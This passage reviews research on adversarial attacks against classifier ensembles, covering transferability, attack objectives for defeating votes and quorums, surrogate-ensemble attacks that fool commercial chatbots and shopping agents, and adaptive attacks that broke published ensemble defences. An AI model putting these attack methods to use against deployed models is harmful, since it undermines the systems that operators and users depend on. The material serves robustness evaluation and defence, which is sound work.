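Both Rashomon-set theorems assume a given function that assigns a perturbation to each input, and p and ρ describe how the members fail under that function. An attacker can pick any function within the perturbation limit, so both numbers depend on the attack as well as the members. A stronger attack raises p, and the theorems no longer apply once p passes one half. In the paper's tests on three datasets, an attack that could flip a single yes-or-no feature lowered the accuracy of all but one of the decision trees by at least 60 percentage points. This result shows how quickly p can pass one half, but it does not show that one change would fool most of the trees, because each tree faced an attack made specifically for it.

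Even if members fail independently, an attacker can search for a change that fools the majority. Suppose that each change an attacker might try fools each of five members with probability 0.3, independently of the other members and of earlier tries. One try defeats the majority 16% of the time, but at least one of ten tries succeeds with probability 83%. With 21 members, at least one of 100 tries succeeds with probability 93%. The number of tries needed would grow exponentially with the number of members if the failures stayed independent, but an attacker with access to gradients uses them to choose changes instead of trying changes at random.

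Engineers met a similar problem with redundant software, where several teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they will not share faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss whether this approach also works against deliberate attacks. They consider two intrusion detectors, A and B, that monitor the same network:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_AQ_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

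P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the detectors' chances of missing it, and Q_A and Q_B are their average miss rates (unrelated to the Q-statistic). The formula assumes that the detectors miss any particular attack independently. Their misses can still be dependent overall, because some attacks are harder than others for both detectors.

For example, suppose two types of attack are equally common, and each detector misses 30% of attacks overall:

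| Detectors | Misses of type 1 | Misses of type 2 | Both miss, equal mix | Both miss, only type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | A 10%, B 10% | A 50%, B 50% | 13% | 25% |
| Opposite weaknesses | A 10%, B 50% | A 50%, B 10% | 5% | 5% |

If the two detectors have the same weakness, 13% of attacks in an equal mix of the two types get past both detectors, compared with 9% if their failures were independent. An attacker who notices the weakness and uses only type 2 raises this to 25%. If the detectors have opposite weaknesses, only 5% of attacks get past both, whichever type the attacker chooses.

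Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately choosing detectors with opposite weaknesses. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, and note that attackers control the mix of types. Separate measurements are better evidence than a low average correlation, but they only cover the types the defender has thought of, and an attacker may find another that both detectors miss.

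Littlewood and Strigini argue that the value of redundancy in security depends on the attack, in answer to the common objection that whoever can defeat one copy of a defence can also defeat two. Each extra server adds to an attacker's work if it has a separate password to guess, but adds almost nothing if all the servers run software with the same back door. In experiments with redundant programs, the versions' failures were strongly correlated, yet the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions. Those failures were accidental, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed draw from this work the point that, in security, the common cause of failure is an adversary, who can look for whatever the members share.

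### Why attacks transfer between models

Neural networks trained for the same task often have something in common that an attacker can use. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transferability by the direction of a model's weights: an effective perturbation lines up with the weights, and models that learn the same task can end up with similar ones. The Rashomon-set paper makes this exact for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Let a model's margin be the amount by which its score favours the correct class. An attacker who crafts a perturbation of L2 size η against a model with weights ŵ lowers the margin of another model, with weights w, by

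$$\eta\,\lVert w\rVert_2\cos(w,\hat{w})$$

If the two sets of weights point in the same direction, the attack has its full effect on the second model. It has half that effect if they are 60 degrees apart, and none if they are at right angles.

Disagreement on ordinary inputs can be a misleading sign that models will fail independently under attack. Suppose two linear models have the same weights but different thresholds, so their decision boundaries are parallel. They disagree on every input between the boundaries, and there may be many such inputs. Yet an attack that moves an input in the worst direction for one model also moves it in the worst direction for the other.

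Giving members weights at right angles to each other does not make a linear ensemble safe either. If five such members have equal margins, a perturbation made for one has no effect on the other four, but an attacker can add together the perturbations for three members and defeat the majority. The combined perturbation has an L2 size only √3 times that of the perturbation that defeats one member. In this case, perfect diversity means the attacker needs a perturbation 73% larger, which is a useful gain but far less than the exponential protection that seemed to follow from independence.

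Real models fall between these extremes. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* also tested ten image classifiers that shared a pretrained network but used different reasoning steps on top of it. PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 lowered the targeted model's accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%. The other nine models averaged 61.7% on the same altered images, a loss of 36 percentage points compared with the target's 53. Two thirds of the damage therefore transferred, though the paper describes the transfer as poor. The shared network may account for much of this transfer.

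Small decision trees gave results more favourable to diversity. On each of six datasets, the researchers collected about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees of nearly equal accuracy, attacked the best one, and tested the altered inputs on the rest. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to resist the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the datasets. However, the attack was designed to fool only the best tree.

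In a further test, the attack had to fool up to ten very different trees at once. The more trees it had to fool, the fewer inputs it found that fooled any of them, which supports the premise that a search may fail because no suitable input exists. However, the attack had to defeat every selected tree, while an attack on a majority vote has to defeat only just over half. According to the paper, the test stopped at ten trees because searching over many was slow. Neural networks have gradients, which make the search much easier.

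Liu and colleagues report that attacks also transfer less often when the attacker needs a particular wrong label than when any error will do, and that different networks seldom give the same altered image the same wrong label. An ensemble with a quorum is therefore less likely to give a wrong answer than the double-fault rate would suggest, but an attack can still make it abstain.

Developers can try to train an ensemble's members so that attacks transfer less between them. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, found that making the networks' gradients differ helped less when there were more than two networks, and they added a direct penalty for transfer.

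### A benefit that does not need independence

An ensemble can also resist attacks by spreading weight more evenly across features, an idea explored in early research on spam filters. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. If a few words have most of the weight, a spammer only has to change those few. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether two standard ensemble methods could spread the weight more evenly. Bagging trains each member on a different random sample of the data, and the random subspace method gives each member a different random selection of the features.

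Suppose five words in a message contribute 10 points towards a "spam" verdict. If one word contributes 6 points and the others 1 each, removing the 6-point word takes away 60% of the score. If each contributes 2 points, the spammer has to remove three words for the same effect. A companion paper, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010), found "some hints" that ensembles can help by spreading weight more evenly, and noted that earlier research had given different reasons for their usefulness.

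The average of several linear filters is itself a linear filter, so this benefit does not depend on the members failing on different messages. It comes from making the combined filter less reliant on any one feature. Spreading the weight over more words helps against a spammer who can change only a few, but not against one who can rewrite the whole message. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite this research for the less hopeful conclusion that an attacker who finds a property all the members rely on can defeat the whole ensemble with the effort of defeating one.

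## Attacks optimised against all members together

An attacker with access to every member can use gradients to search for a weakness they share. The attacker treats the ensemble as one function of the input, computes a single gradient through all the members, and uses it to run FGSM or PGD. The result depends on what the attacker combines before taking the gradient.

### Combining logits, probabilities or losses

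Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared three options:

$$J_{\text{logits}} = L\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(\textstyle\sum_m w_m f_m(x)\big),\, y\Big)$$

$$J_{\text{probabilities}} = L\Big(\textstyle\sum_m w_m\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_m(x)\big),\, y\Big)$$

$$J_{\text{losses}} = \textstyle\sum_m w_m\, L\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_m(x)\big),\, y\Big)$$

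As before, f_m(x) gives the logits of member m. The weights w_m sum to one, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of class y.

The experiment used four classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Dong and colleagues attacked three of them together and then tried the altered images on the fourth. Each pixel could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack was an iterated FGSM with momentum, which carries over gradients from earlier steps so that the direction changes less from one step to the next. The success rates were:

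| Combined quantity | Attacked three | Unseen Inception v3 | Attacked three | Unseen ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 99.6% | 87.9% | 99.6% | 69.6% |
| Probabilities | 97.1% | 83.3% | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| Losses | 97.0% | 81.9% | 98.8% | 65.2% |

Across all the models and attack methods, combining logits came first in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The options also differ in how much influence each member has on the next step. In a two-class problem, let p_m be the probability that member m still gives the correct class, and let its margin be the difference between its two logits. By the chain rule, each member's margin affects the objective in proportion to a factor that depends on p_m. Suppose the attack has already fooled one member, which gives the correct class a probability of only 0.01, while a second member is still right:

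| Combined quantity | Factor | Second member's share if it gives the correct class 0.9 | Second member's share if it gives the correct class 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, pushing away from the correct class | 1 − p_m | 9% | 0.1% |
| Losses, pulling towards a chosen wrong class | p_m | 99% | 99% |
| Probabilities | p_m(1 − p_m) | 90% | 9% |
| Logits | the same for all | 50% | 50% |

An attack that combines the members' cross-entropy losses focuses almost entirely on the member it has already fooled, because that member's loss can keep rising without limit as its prediction gets worse. Combining probabilities avoids this, but makes little initial progress against a member that is very confident in the correct class, because that member's probability barely changes at first. Combining logits avoids both problems, although the attack can still succeed by pushing one member's logits to an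 extreme.

These shares assume that both margins respond equally to pixel changes. A robust member's margin usually responds weakly, which gives more influence to members that are easy to fool. If the fooled member's margin is ten times as sensitive as the second member's, the second member's share under logit fusion drops from 50% to 9%.

He, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A New Ensemble Method for Concessively Targeted Multi-model Attack*, encountered this problem when attacking two networks that were easy to fool and a third that Facebook had trained to be extremely robust. When they averaged the three losses and aimed for any wrong label, they fooled the robust network on only 15.6% of images. Aiming for one chosen label on all three fooled it on 22.3%, but it gave the chosen label on only 4.0%. They then kept the chosen label as the goal for the two easy networks but accepted any wrong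 label from the robust one, which fooled it on 62.6%. Alternating between the easy networks and the robust one, instead of averaging all three losses, raised this to 72.1%.

Most of the gain therefore came from setting an easier goal for the attack on the robust network. This fits the factors above, because the attack pushes less on an easily fooled network once that network outputs the chosen label, so the robust network has more influence on the perturbation. The factors alone would also predict a strong effect when all three networks share a target, but the perturbation limit was probably too small to make the robust network output the chosen label.

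The aggregation rule determines whether it matters that a robust member is not fooled. If the ensemble adds its members' logits, an attack on the combined logits directly optimises the quantity that decides the answer, and may succeed while most members are still right, as Yu and colleagues observed. To defeat a majority vote, the attacker needs an objective that counts how many members are fooled.

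### Making every member fail

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, designed an objective for finding inputs on which all the members err. Let d_m(x) be the amount by which member m's logit for the correct class exceeds its highest other logit. The attacker lowers

$$\sum_m \mathrm{ELU}\big(d_m(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ELU}(d)=\begin{cases} d & \text{if } d\ge 0\\ e^{d}-1 & \text{if } d<0\end{cases}$$

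While a member is right, d is positive and the slope is 1, so the member has full influence on the attack. Once it is wrong, d is negative and the slope shrinks to e^d. A member that is wrong by a margin of 3 has 5% of its original influence, so the members that are still right influence the attack more.

Amir and colleagues compared this attack with formal verification, which either finds an allowed change that makes the members fail or proves that none exists. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on a similar set of clothing pictures. For every pair within each group of ten, they searched for joint failures around 200 images at six perturbation limits, making 108,000 searches in total. The best gradient attack found 27,703 joint failures and the verifier found 49,978. On MNIST alone, the attack found a third as many as the verifier. For one MNIST ensemble, the average rate of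 joint failure between two members was 17% when measured with the attack and 45% when measured with verification.

The true number of joint failures may be higher still, because the verifier considered only one wrong class per network and some searches timed out. But the attack was a basic iterated FGSM, and a stronger one would probably close part of the gap. Verification is too slow to replace attacks. Even though each network had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, 35% of the searches over a full ensemble of five MNIST networks did not finish within 24 hours.

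An attacker who faces a quorum of q needs only q members to choose the same wrong class. For a given wrong class, the natural objective is the q-th highest margin in its favour. Once that margin is positive, at least q members choose the class, and the attack does not need the rest. Other ensemble designs call for other objectives. *MORA* reweights the members during the attack to defeat ensembles trained for diversity, and the ARC attack targets systems that pick a member at random.

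### Why several surrogates fool an unseen model

A black-box attacker can use several substitute models, usually called surrogates, instead of one. Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data, the altered image as what the attacker fits to them, and the unseen target as the test. An image fitted to one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that model, but an image that fools several is more likely to exploit something they have in common.

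Their results support this. Images crafted on the best single surrogate fooled the unseen Inception v3 69.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for images crafted on three surrogates together. The results also show overfitting to the surrogate. Images crafted on Inception v3 with a single FGSM step fooled the related Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Images crafted with ten steps without momentum fooled Inception v3 every time, but fooled Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. Adding momentum raised the rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%.

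Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many transfer attacks under equal conditions. A momentum attack crafted on the convolutional network ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.9% of images but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, on only 14.5%. Some published methods failed to beat older baselines in these tests, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

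The number of surrogates matters too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, crafted images on up to 64 classifiers and found that the success rate on unseen models followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the conditions. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

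Attacks that simply average the surrogates' gradients stall when there are many surrogates, because the gradients point in different directions and increasingly cancel out, leaving an average close to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoided this with optimisers that reduce the variance between the gradients or favour directions on which they agree. A defender who relies on conflicting gradients between members can therefore stop plain averaging without stopping attacks that use these optimisers.

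They also crafted images on twelve versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common format, to make chatbots describe an object that was not there. With a limit of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 99% of the images altered to suggest a cat, but a car in 52% of those altered to suggest a car. With a limit of 8/255, the figures were 58% and 22%.

Recent research has made surrogate ensembles faster to use and more varied. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) uses only some of a pool of surrogates at each step. Using two of four surrogates at a time, rather than all four, reduced the time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and the average success rate from 45.2% to 44.4%. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) selects the candidate surrogates whose gradients differ most. Diversity is thus useful to attackers as well, because an image that fools very different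 surrogates has to rely on something more general.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed only three CLIP models as surrogates. Its attack alters a photograph so that it resembles a different target scene in the surrogates' internal representations. The attack rewards high average resemblance and penalises variance between the surrogates, so that success on an easy surrogate cannot make up for failure on a hard one. It also uses several late layers of each surrogate, where earlier attacks had mostly used only the last. It had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks using the same surrogates. The rates were 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

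In one of the paper's examples, a single image made six commercial models give answers that fitted the same false market scene, and wrong agreement of this kind defeats a quorum. Nie and colleagues tested models one at a time, so their averages do not show how often a majority vote would have failed. If an attack fools each member more than half the time, a majority vote fails more often when the members' failures are independent than when they always coincide. For example, if five models each failed on 77% of images, a majority would fail on 77% if the failures always coincided and on 92% if they were independent.

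Transfer still depends on what the attack exploits. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes product pictures that steer shopping agents towards a particular item by drawing the model's internal attention to it. Pictures optimised on three open models also worked on fine-tuned variants of those models, but not on proprietary ones. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because the attack could not target the attention of a model whose architecture was unknown.

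### Combined defences under adaptive attack

In 2017, several research groups had defences that worked against standard attacks, and it seemed plausible that combining them would give more protection. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them, searching for the smallest change to an input that would fool each combination as a whole.

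The first combination, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours, and a copy smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If the classifier's probabilities for the three versions differ too much, the system rejects the image. Its designers had reported that it distinguished clean digits from attacked ones with 99.74% accuracy. He, Wei and colleagues searched for attack images by following the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together. Reducing the number of colours rounds the pixel values, which leaves no useful gradient, so they checked that version only afterwards. They restarted the search from many random points and kept the images that passed the check.

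The second combination has one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of attack. He, Wei and colleagues picked a wrong class at random and optimised the digits against the summed losses of all the members able to choose it. The members voted unanimously for the wrong class, so the system gave the altered digits its highest confidence.

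The third combination uses three separately designed detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it. He, Wei and colleagues turned the highest of the three detection scores into the score for an extra class called "adversarial", which the combined model predicts whenever at least one detector flags the image. An ordinary attack aimed at any other wrong class then had to evade all three detectors.

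The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image tested, and the attack on the detectors also got past all three at once. The average L2 distortions were:

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

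The defences made the attacker change the images more, although He, Wei and colleagues still judged the changes small. Combining the parts added less distortion. On MNIST, reducing the colours alone required a distortion of 3.86, and the full squeezing system raised this by only 23%. On CIFAR-10, the figure was higher for colour reduction alone, at 0.945, than for the full system. This suggests that the search against colour reduction had not found the smallest possible change, and that such distortion figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs. The three versions of the attacked CIFAR-10 images also differed less from each other, on average, than those of the clean images, so a check on disagreement would have rated the attacked images as safer.

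He, Wei and colleagues attribute the weakness of the three detectors to transferability. Images crafted to evade one of the first two detectors also evaded the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little. Images crafted to evade one of the first two evaded the other only 43% or 51% of the time, depending on which was targeted, but the joint attack still evaded both. Low transferability between members is therefore weak evidence that an attack on all of them will fail.

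In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) asked whether another defence was robust because it used an ensemble. Each member receives the image after a fixed transformation, such as a rotation, a blur or compression. When the transformations were reversible, a PGD attack on a single member lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Some other attacks did little harm when aimed at one member, but became effective when Liao and colleagues combined the perturbations for all the members. DeepFool, for example, then lowered accuracy to about 20%.

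With irreversible transformations, accuracy under PGD stayed at around 50%, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the transformations rather than the number of members. Even that robustness is uncertain, because the attacker could not carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation, and Liao and colleagues used only attacks that transfer from single members.

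Detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions often combine neural networks with decision trees, which have no gradient for an attacker to follow. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested such ensembles on five datasets with 15 attacks, including some that need no gradient and some that reuse perturbations from other models. The ensembles were not reliably more robust than single models, and adaptive attacks easily defeated simple ensemble defences.

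### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that builds an ensemble inside a single network. The defence shrinks copies of an image to several different resolutions, adds random noise, enlarges the copies to full size and adds noise again, along with random shifts in colour and contrast. The network processes all the copies together. The ensemble's members are small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers, each of which produces its own logits.

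The aggregation rule, CrossMax, has three steps:

1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the members, and answer with the class that comes out on top.

Suppose five members choose between "horse" and "airplane". Four favour "horse" by 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the fifth favours "airplane" by 20. Adding the logits gives "airplane" a lead of 14. CrossMax instead compares the third-highest score for each class, which is 0 for "horse" and −1 for "airplane", so "horse" wins and the fifth member cannot decide the result alone.

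Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under an L∞ limit of 8/255. Most successful defences train the network on adversarial examples, but theirs did not. The gradients also made visual sense, which was encouraging. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

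Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the released code. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used in the original evaluation, its robust accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then found signs of gradient masking, which makes a defence look robust only because the gradients an attack follows are uninformative. A plot of the loss around an image showed many sharp spikes, where a gradient attack easily gets stuck. Most of the spikes disappeared when they fixed the system's random choices.

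A second check tested the attack itself. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the network's last layer and retrained it so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the limit. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the original evaluation code succeeded only 60% of the time. Its failures against the real defence were therefore poor evidence that the defence was robust.

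Their own attack used known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, optimised the image against this easier system, and tested the result on the real one. To deal with the randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random versions of each step. The robust accuracy fell as they added each technique:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
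| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Crafted against a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10. CrossMax limits the influence of any single member, but much of its apparent strength came from obstructing the attacker's gradient. The figures come from 100 test images and are averaged over ten runs. The runs varied by a few percentage points, so the averages are precise enough to show a drop of this size.

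The first version of the attack report contained a serious error, which Fort discovered. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the perturbation limit from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. The changes could therefore add up to ten times the allowed size. The corrected version also includes a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, and the figures above come from it.

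The result does not show how robust an ensemble of separate networks would be, because these members share most of one network and therefore many of its weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported higher robustness for larger models combined with adversarial training. They did not release those models, so that claim has not been tested against the new attacks.

### What a sound test needs

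A test of an ensemble should include at least the following:

- An objective that matches the aggregation rule. An attack on averaged losses may leave a robust member standing, and its failure against a vote then shows little.
- A smooth replacement for any part that blocks gradients, such as rounding, vote counting or CrossMax. The attacker optimises against the replacement, and the tester counts success only on the real system.
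- Gradients averaged over any randomness, with enough samples that adding more no longer helps. Against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the gains levelled off at about 100. If the system is random, the test should also attack images that it misclassified at first, because it may get them right on the next run.
- Evidence that the attack can succeed, from a modified model with known adversarial examples or, for very small networks, from a verifier.
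- A comparison with the best single member and with each component alone, under the same limit and with equally strong attacks. Otherwise the ensemble may get credit for the robustness of one of its parts.
- An independent check of the attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the altered images to disk, and a separate program measures the perturbations against the originals and runs the unmodified defence.

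The test should also report abstentions separately from wrong answers.

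## Training members to fail on different inputs

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to have weaknesses in common, which an attacker can exploit by optimising against all of them at once. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups tried to remove these common weaknesses by training the members together. The usual approach adds a penalty for similarity to the members' ordinary losses:

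$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_m L\big(f_m(x), y\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{similarity}(f_1, \dots, f_M)$$

The number λ sets how much similarity costs. The methods differ mainly in which property of the members they compare.

### Four kinds of diversity

Rewarding members for giving different answers would harm accuracy, because modern networks are right on nearly all of their training data. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore left the correct class out of the comparison. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), makes the members differ in how they spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes. It subtracts this term from the loss:

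$$\alpha\,H(F) + \beta \log\det\big(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\big)$$

F is the average of the members' probabilities, and H is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Each column of M̃ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length one. The determinant is 1 if the columns are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are identical. The columns would be at right angles if three members shown a picture of a dog each gave 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 to each of three wrong classes to which the other two members gave a probability of 0. Without the entropy term, the loss would be lowest when every member gave the correct class a probability of 1, which would leave no probability for the wrong classes.

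ADP is meant to make an attack that pushes one member towards "frog" push another towards something else. But it acts on the members' outputs for the training images, and only indirectly on how those outputs change when an attacker alters the image.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared the members' gradients instead. If g_m is the gradient of member m's loss with respect to the input, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

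$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. The formula smoothly approximates the highest cosine among all pairs of gradients. With two members, the highest cosine can be as low as −1, but with five it cannot be below −0.25. This may be one reason Abdelnabi and Fritz found that making gradients differ helped less with more than two networks.

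DVERGE, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, introduced, tries to diversify the members' non-robust features. These are patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and that small changes to the image can create or destroy. To find such patterns in member j, DVERGE takes a picture x of, say, a ship and a picture x_s of a cat. It then changes the cat slightly until member j represents it internally like the ship:

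$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \lVert h_j(z) - h_j(x)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - x_s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here h_j is the output of one of member j's hidden layers. A person still sees a cat, but member j will probably answer "ship". DVERGE trains every other member i to answer "cat", the correct label y_s, by minimising

$$\sum_{j\ne i} L\big(f_i(x'_j), y_s\big)$$

Each member in turn learns to resist images that exploit the others' weaknesses. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, a member does not have to resist attacks on itself, so it may keep using non-robust features as long as they differ from the others'.

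The fourth method, transferability reduced smooth training, comes from *TRS* (2021). For each pair of members, it adds two penalties:

$$\lambda_1\,\lvert\cos(g_a, g_b)\rvert + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\lVert g_a(\hat x)\rVert_2 + \lVert g_b(\hat x)\rVert_2\Big)$$

The first penalty is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal. GAL is lowest when they are opposite, but then any change that helps one member hurts the other. Training searches near each training image for the point where the gradients are largest, and the second penalty shrinks them there. Smaller gradients tend to make a model smoother, meaning its gradient changes less from one input to the next.

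### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

Consider two members in a two-class problem. An attacker can change an image by u in one direction and by v in another direction at right angles to it, with a total L2 size of at most 1. Each member's margin is positive while it is right. In the first ensemble, both members are linear:

$$A = 1 - 1.2u, \qquad B = 1 - 1.2v$$

In the second, they are curved:

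$$A = 1 - 1.2u - 1.2v^2, \qquad B = 1 - 1.2v - 1.2u^2$$

At the clean image, where u and v are 0, both ensembles have the same margins and the same orthogonal gradients. GAL would therefore give them the same score there. Under attack, they behave very differently:

| Change (u, v) | Linear A | Linear B | Curved A | Curved B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.20 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
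| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The change (1, 0) follows A's gradient without using B's. In the linear ensemble, it fools only A. No allowed change fools both linear members, because u and v would both have to exceed 0.83, for a total size of at least 1.18, which is over the limit. In the curved ensemble, (1, 0) fools both members because B's gradient turns as the image changes. At (1, 0), the cosine between the curved members' gradients is 0.89.

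Checking the gradients at more points does not fully solve the problem. *TRS* points out that if two decision boundaries are jagged enough, they can be arbitrarily close together while the gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere.

The paper also proves an upper limit on how often a targeted attack made for model F transfers to model G:

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

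The ξ terms are the models' average losses on clean inputs, and ℓ_min is either model's lowest loss for the attacker's chosen class on a clean input. B is the largest gradient magnitude, S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. The theorem applies only when the denominator is positive.

With invented values of 0.1 for the sum of the two losses, 4 for ℓ_min and 2 for εB, the theorem gives:

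| Highest cosine S | Curvature term βε² | Limit on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 0 | none |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0 | 17% |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.3 | 35% |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.6 | none |

Orthogonal gradients lower the limit, but enough curvature removes the guarantee. Smaller gradients also lower the limit, even if they all point the same way. With εB at 1.8 and no curvature, the limit is 25% for gradients with a cosine of 1. Some of the benefit of TRS training may therefore come from making each member harder to fool rather than from diversity. In the paper's tests, the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the gradient penalty.

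A companion theorem gives a lower limit that rises as the gradients become more alike. Both theorems use the extreme values of the cosine and curvature over all possible inputs, but training controls these quantities only around the training images. The theorems therefore explain why the two penalties should be combined, but they do not certify a trained ensemble.

### What stronger attacks found

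Pang and colleagues trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the whole ensemble with full access. Under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.01, an ordinary ensemble classified 23.4% of the images correctly and ADP 48.4%. ADP did not reduce accuracy on clean images. However, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed some odd results: ADP seemed more robust than adversarial training, which was unlikely, and PGD tended to do worse than the same attack without a random start.

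Both oddities suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. They took only ten steps of a tenth of the limit each, so a pixel that started on the wrong side could not reach the opposite edge. Tramèr and colleagues kept the released model and improved the attack in stages:

| Attack on ADP | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
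| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The second attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. None of this needed a new loss function or special knowledge of ADP. The defence had looked robust because the attacks first used to test it had not converged.

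Tramèr and colleagues also broke two ensembles with other kinds of diversity. In one, each member learned to answer a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the ensemble chose the class whose expected answers were closest to the members' answers. An attack that avoided a numerically unstable calculation reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% at a limit of 0.031. The other ensemble took a majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. PGD against the average of their probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5%, although the average was not the right objective for attacking a vote.

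Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against attacks that transfer from a separate surrogate ensemble. With five networks and a perturbation limit of 0.03, accuracy under the most successful of five attacks rose from 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble to 50.0% with GAL. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. With a limit three times as large, accuracy under attack with GAL was only 11.7%.

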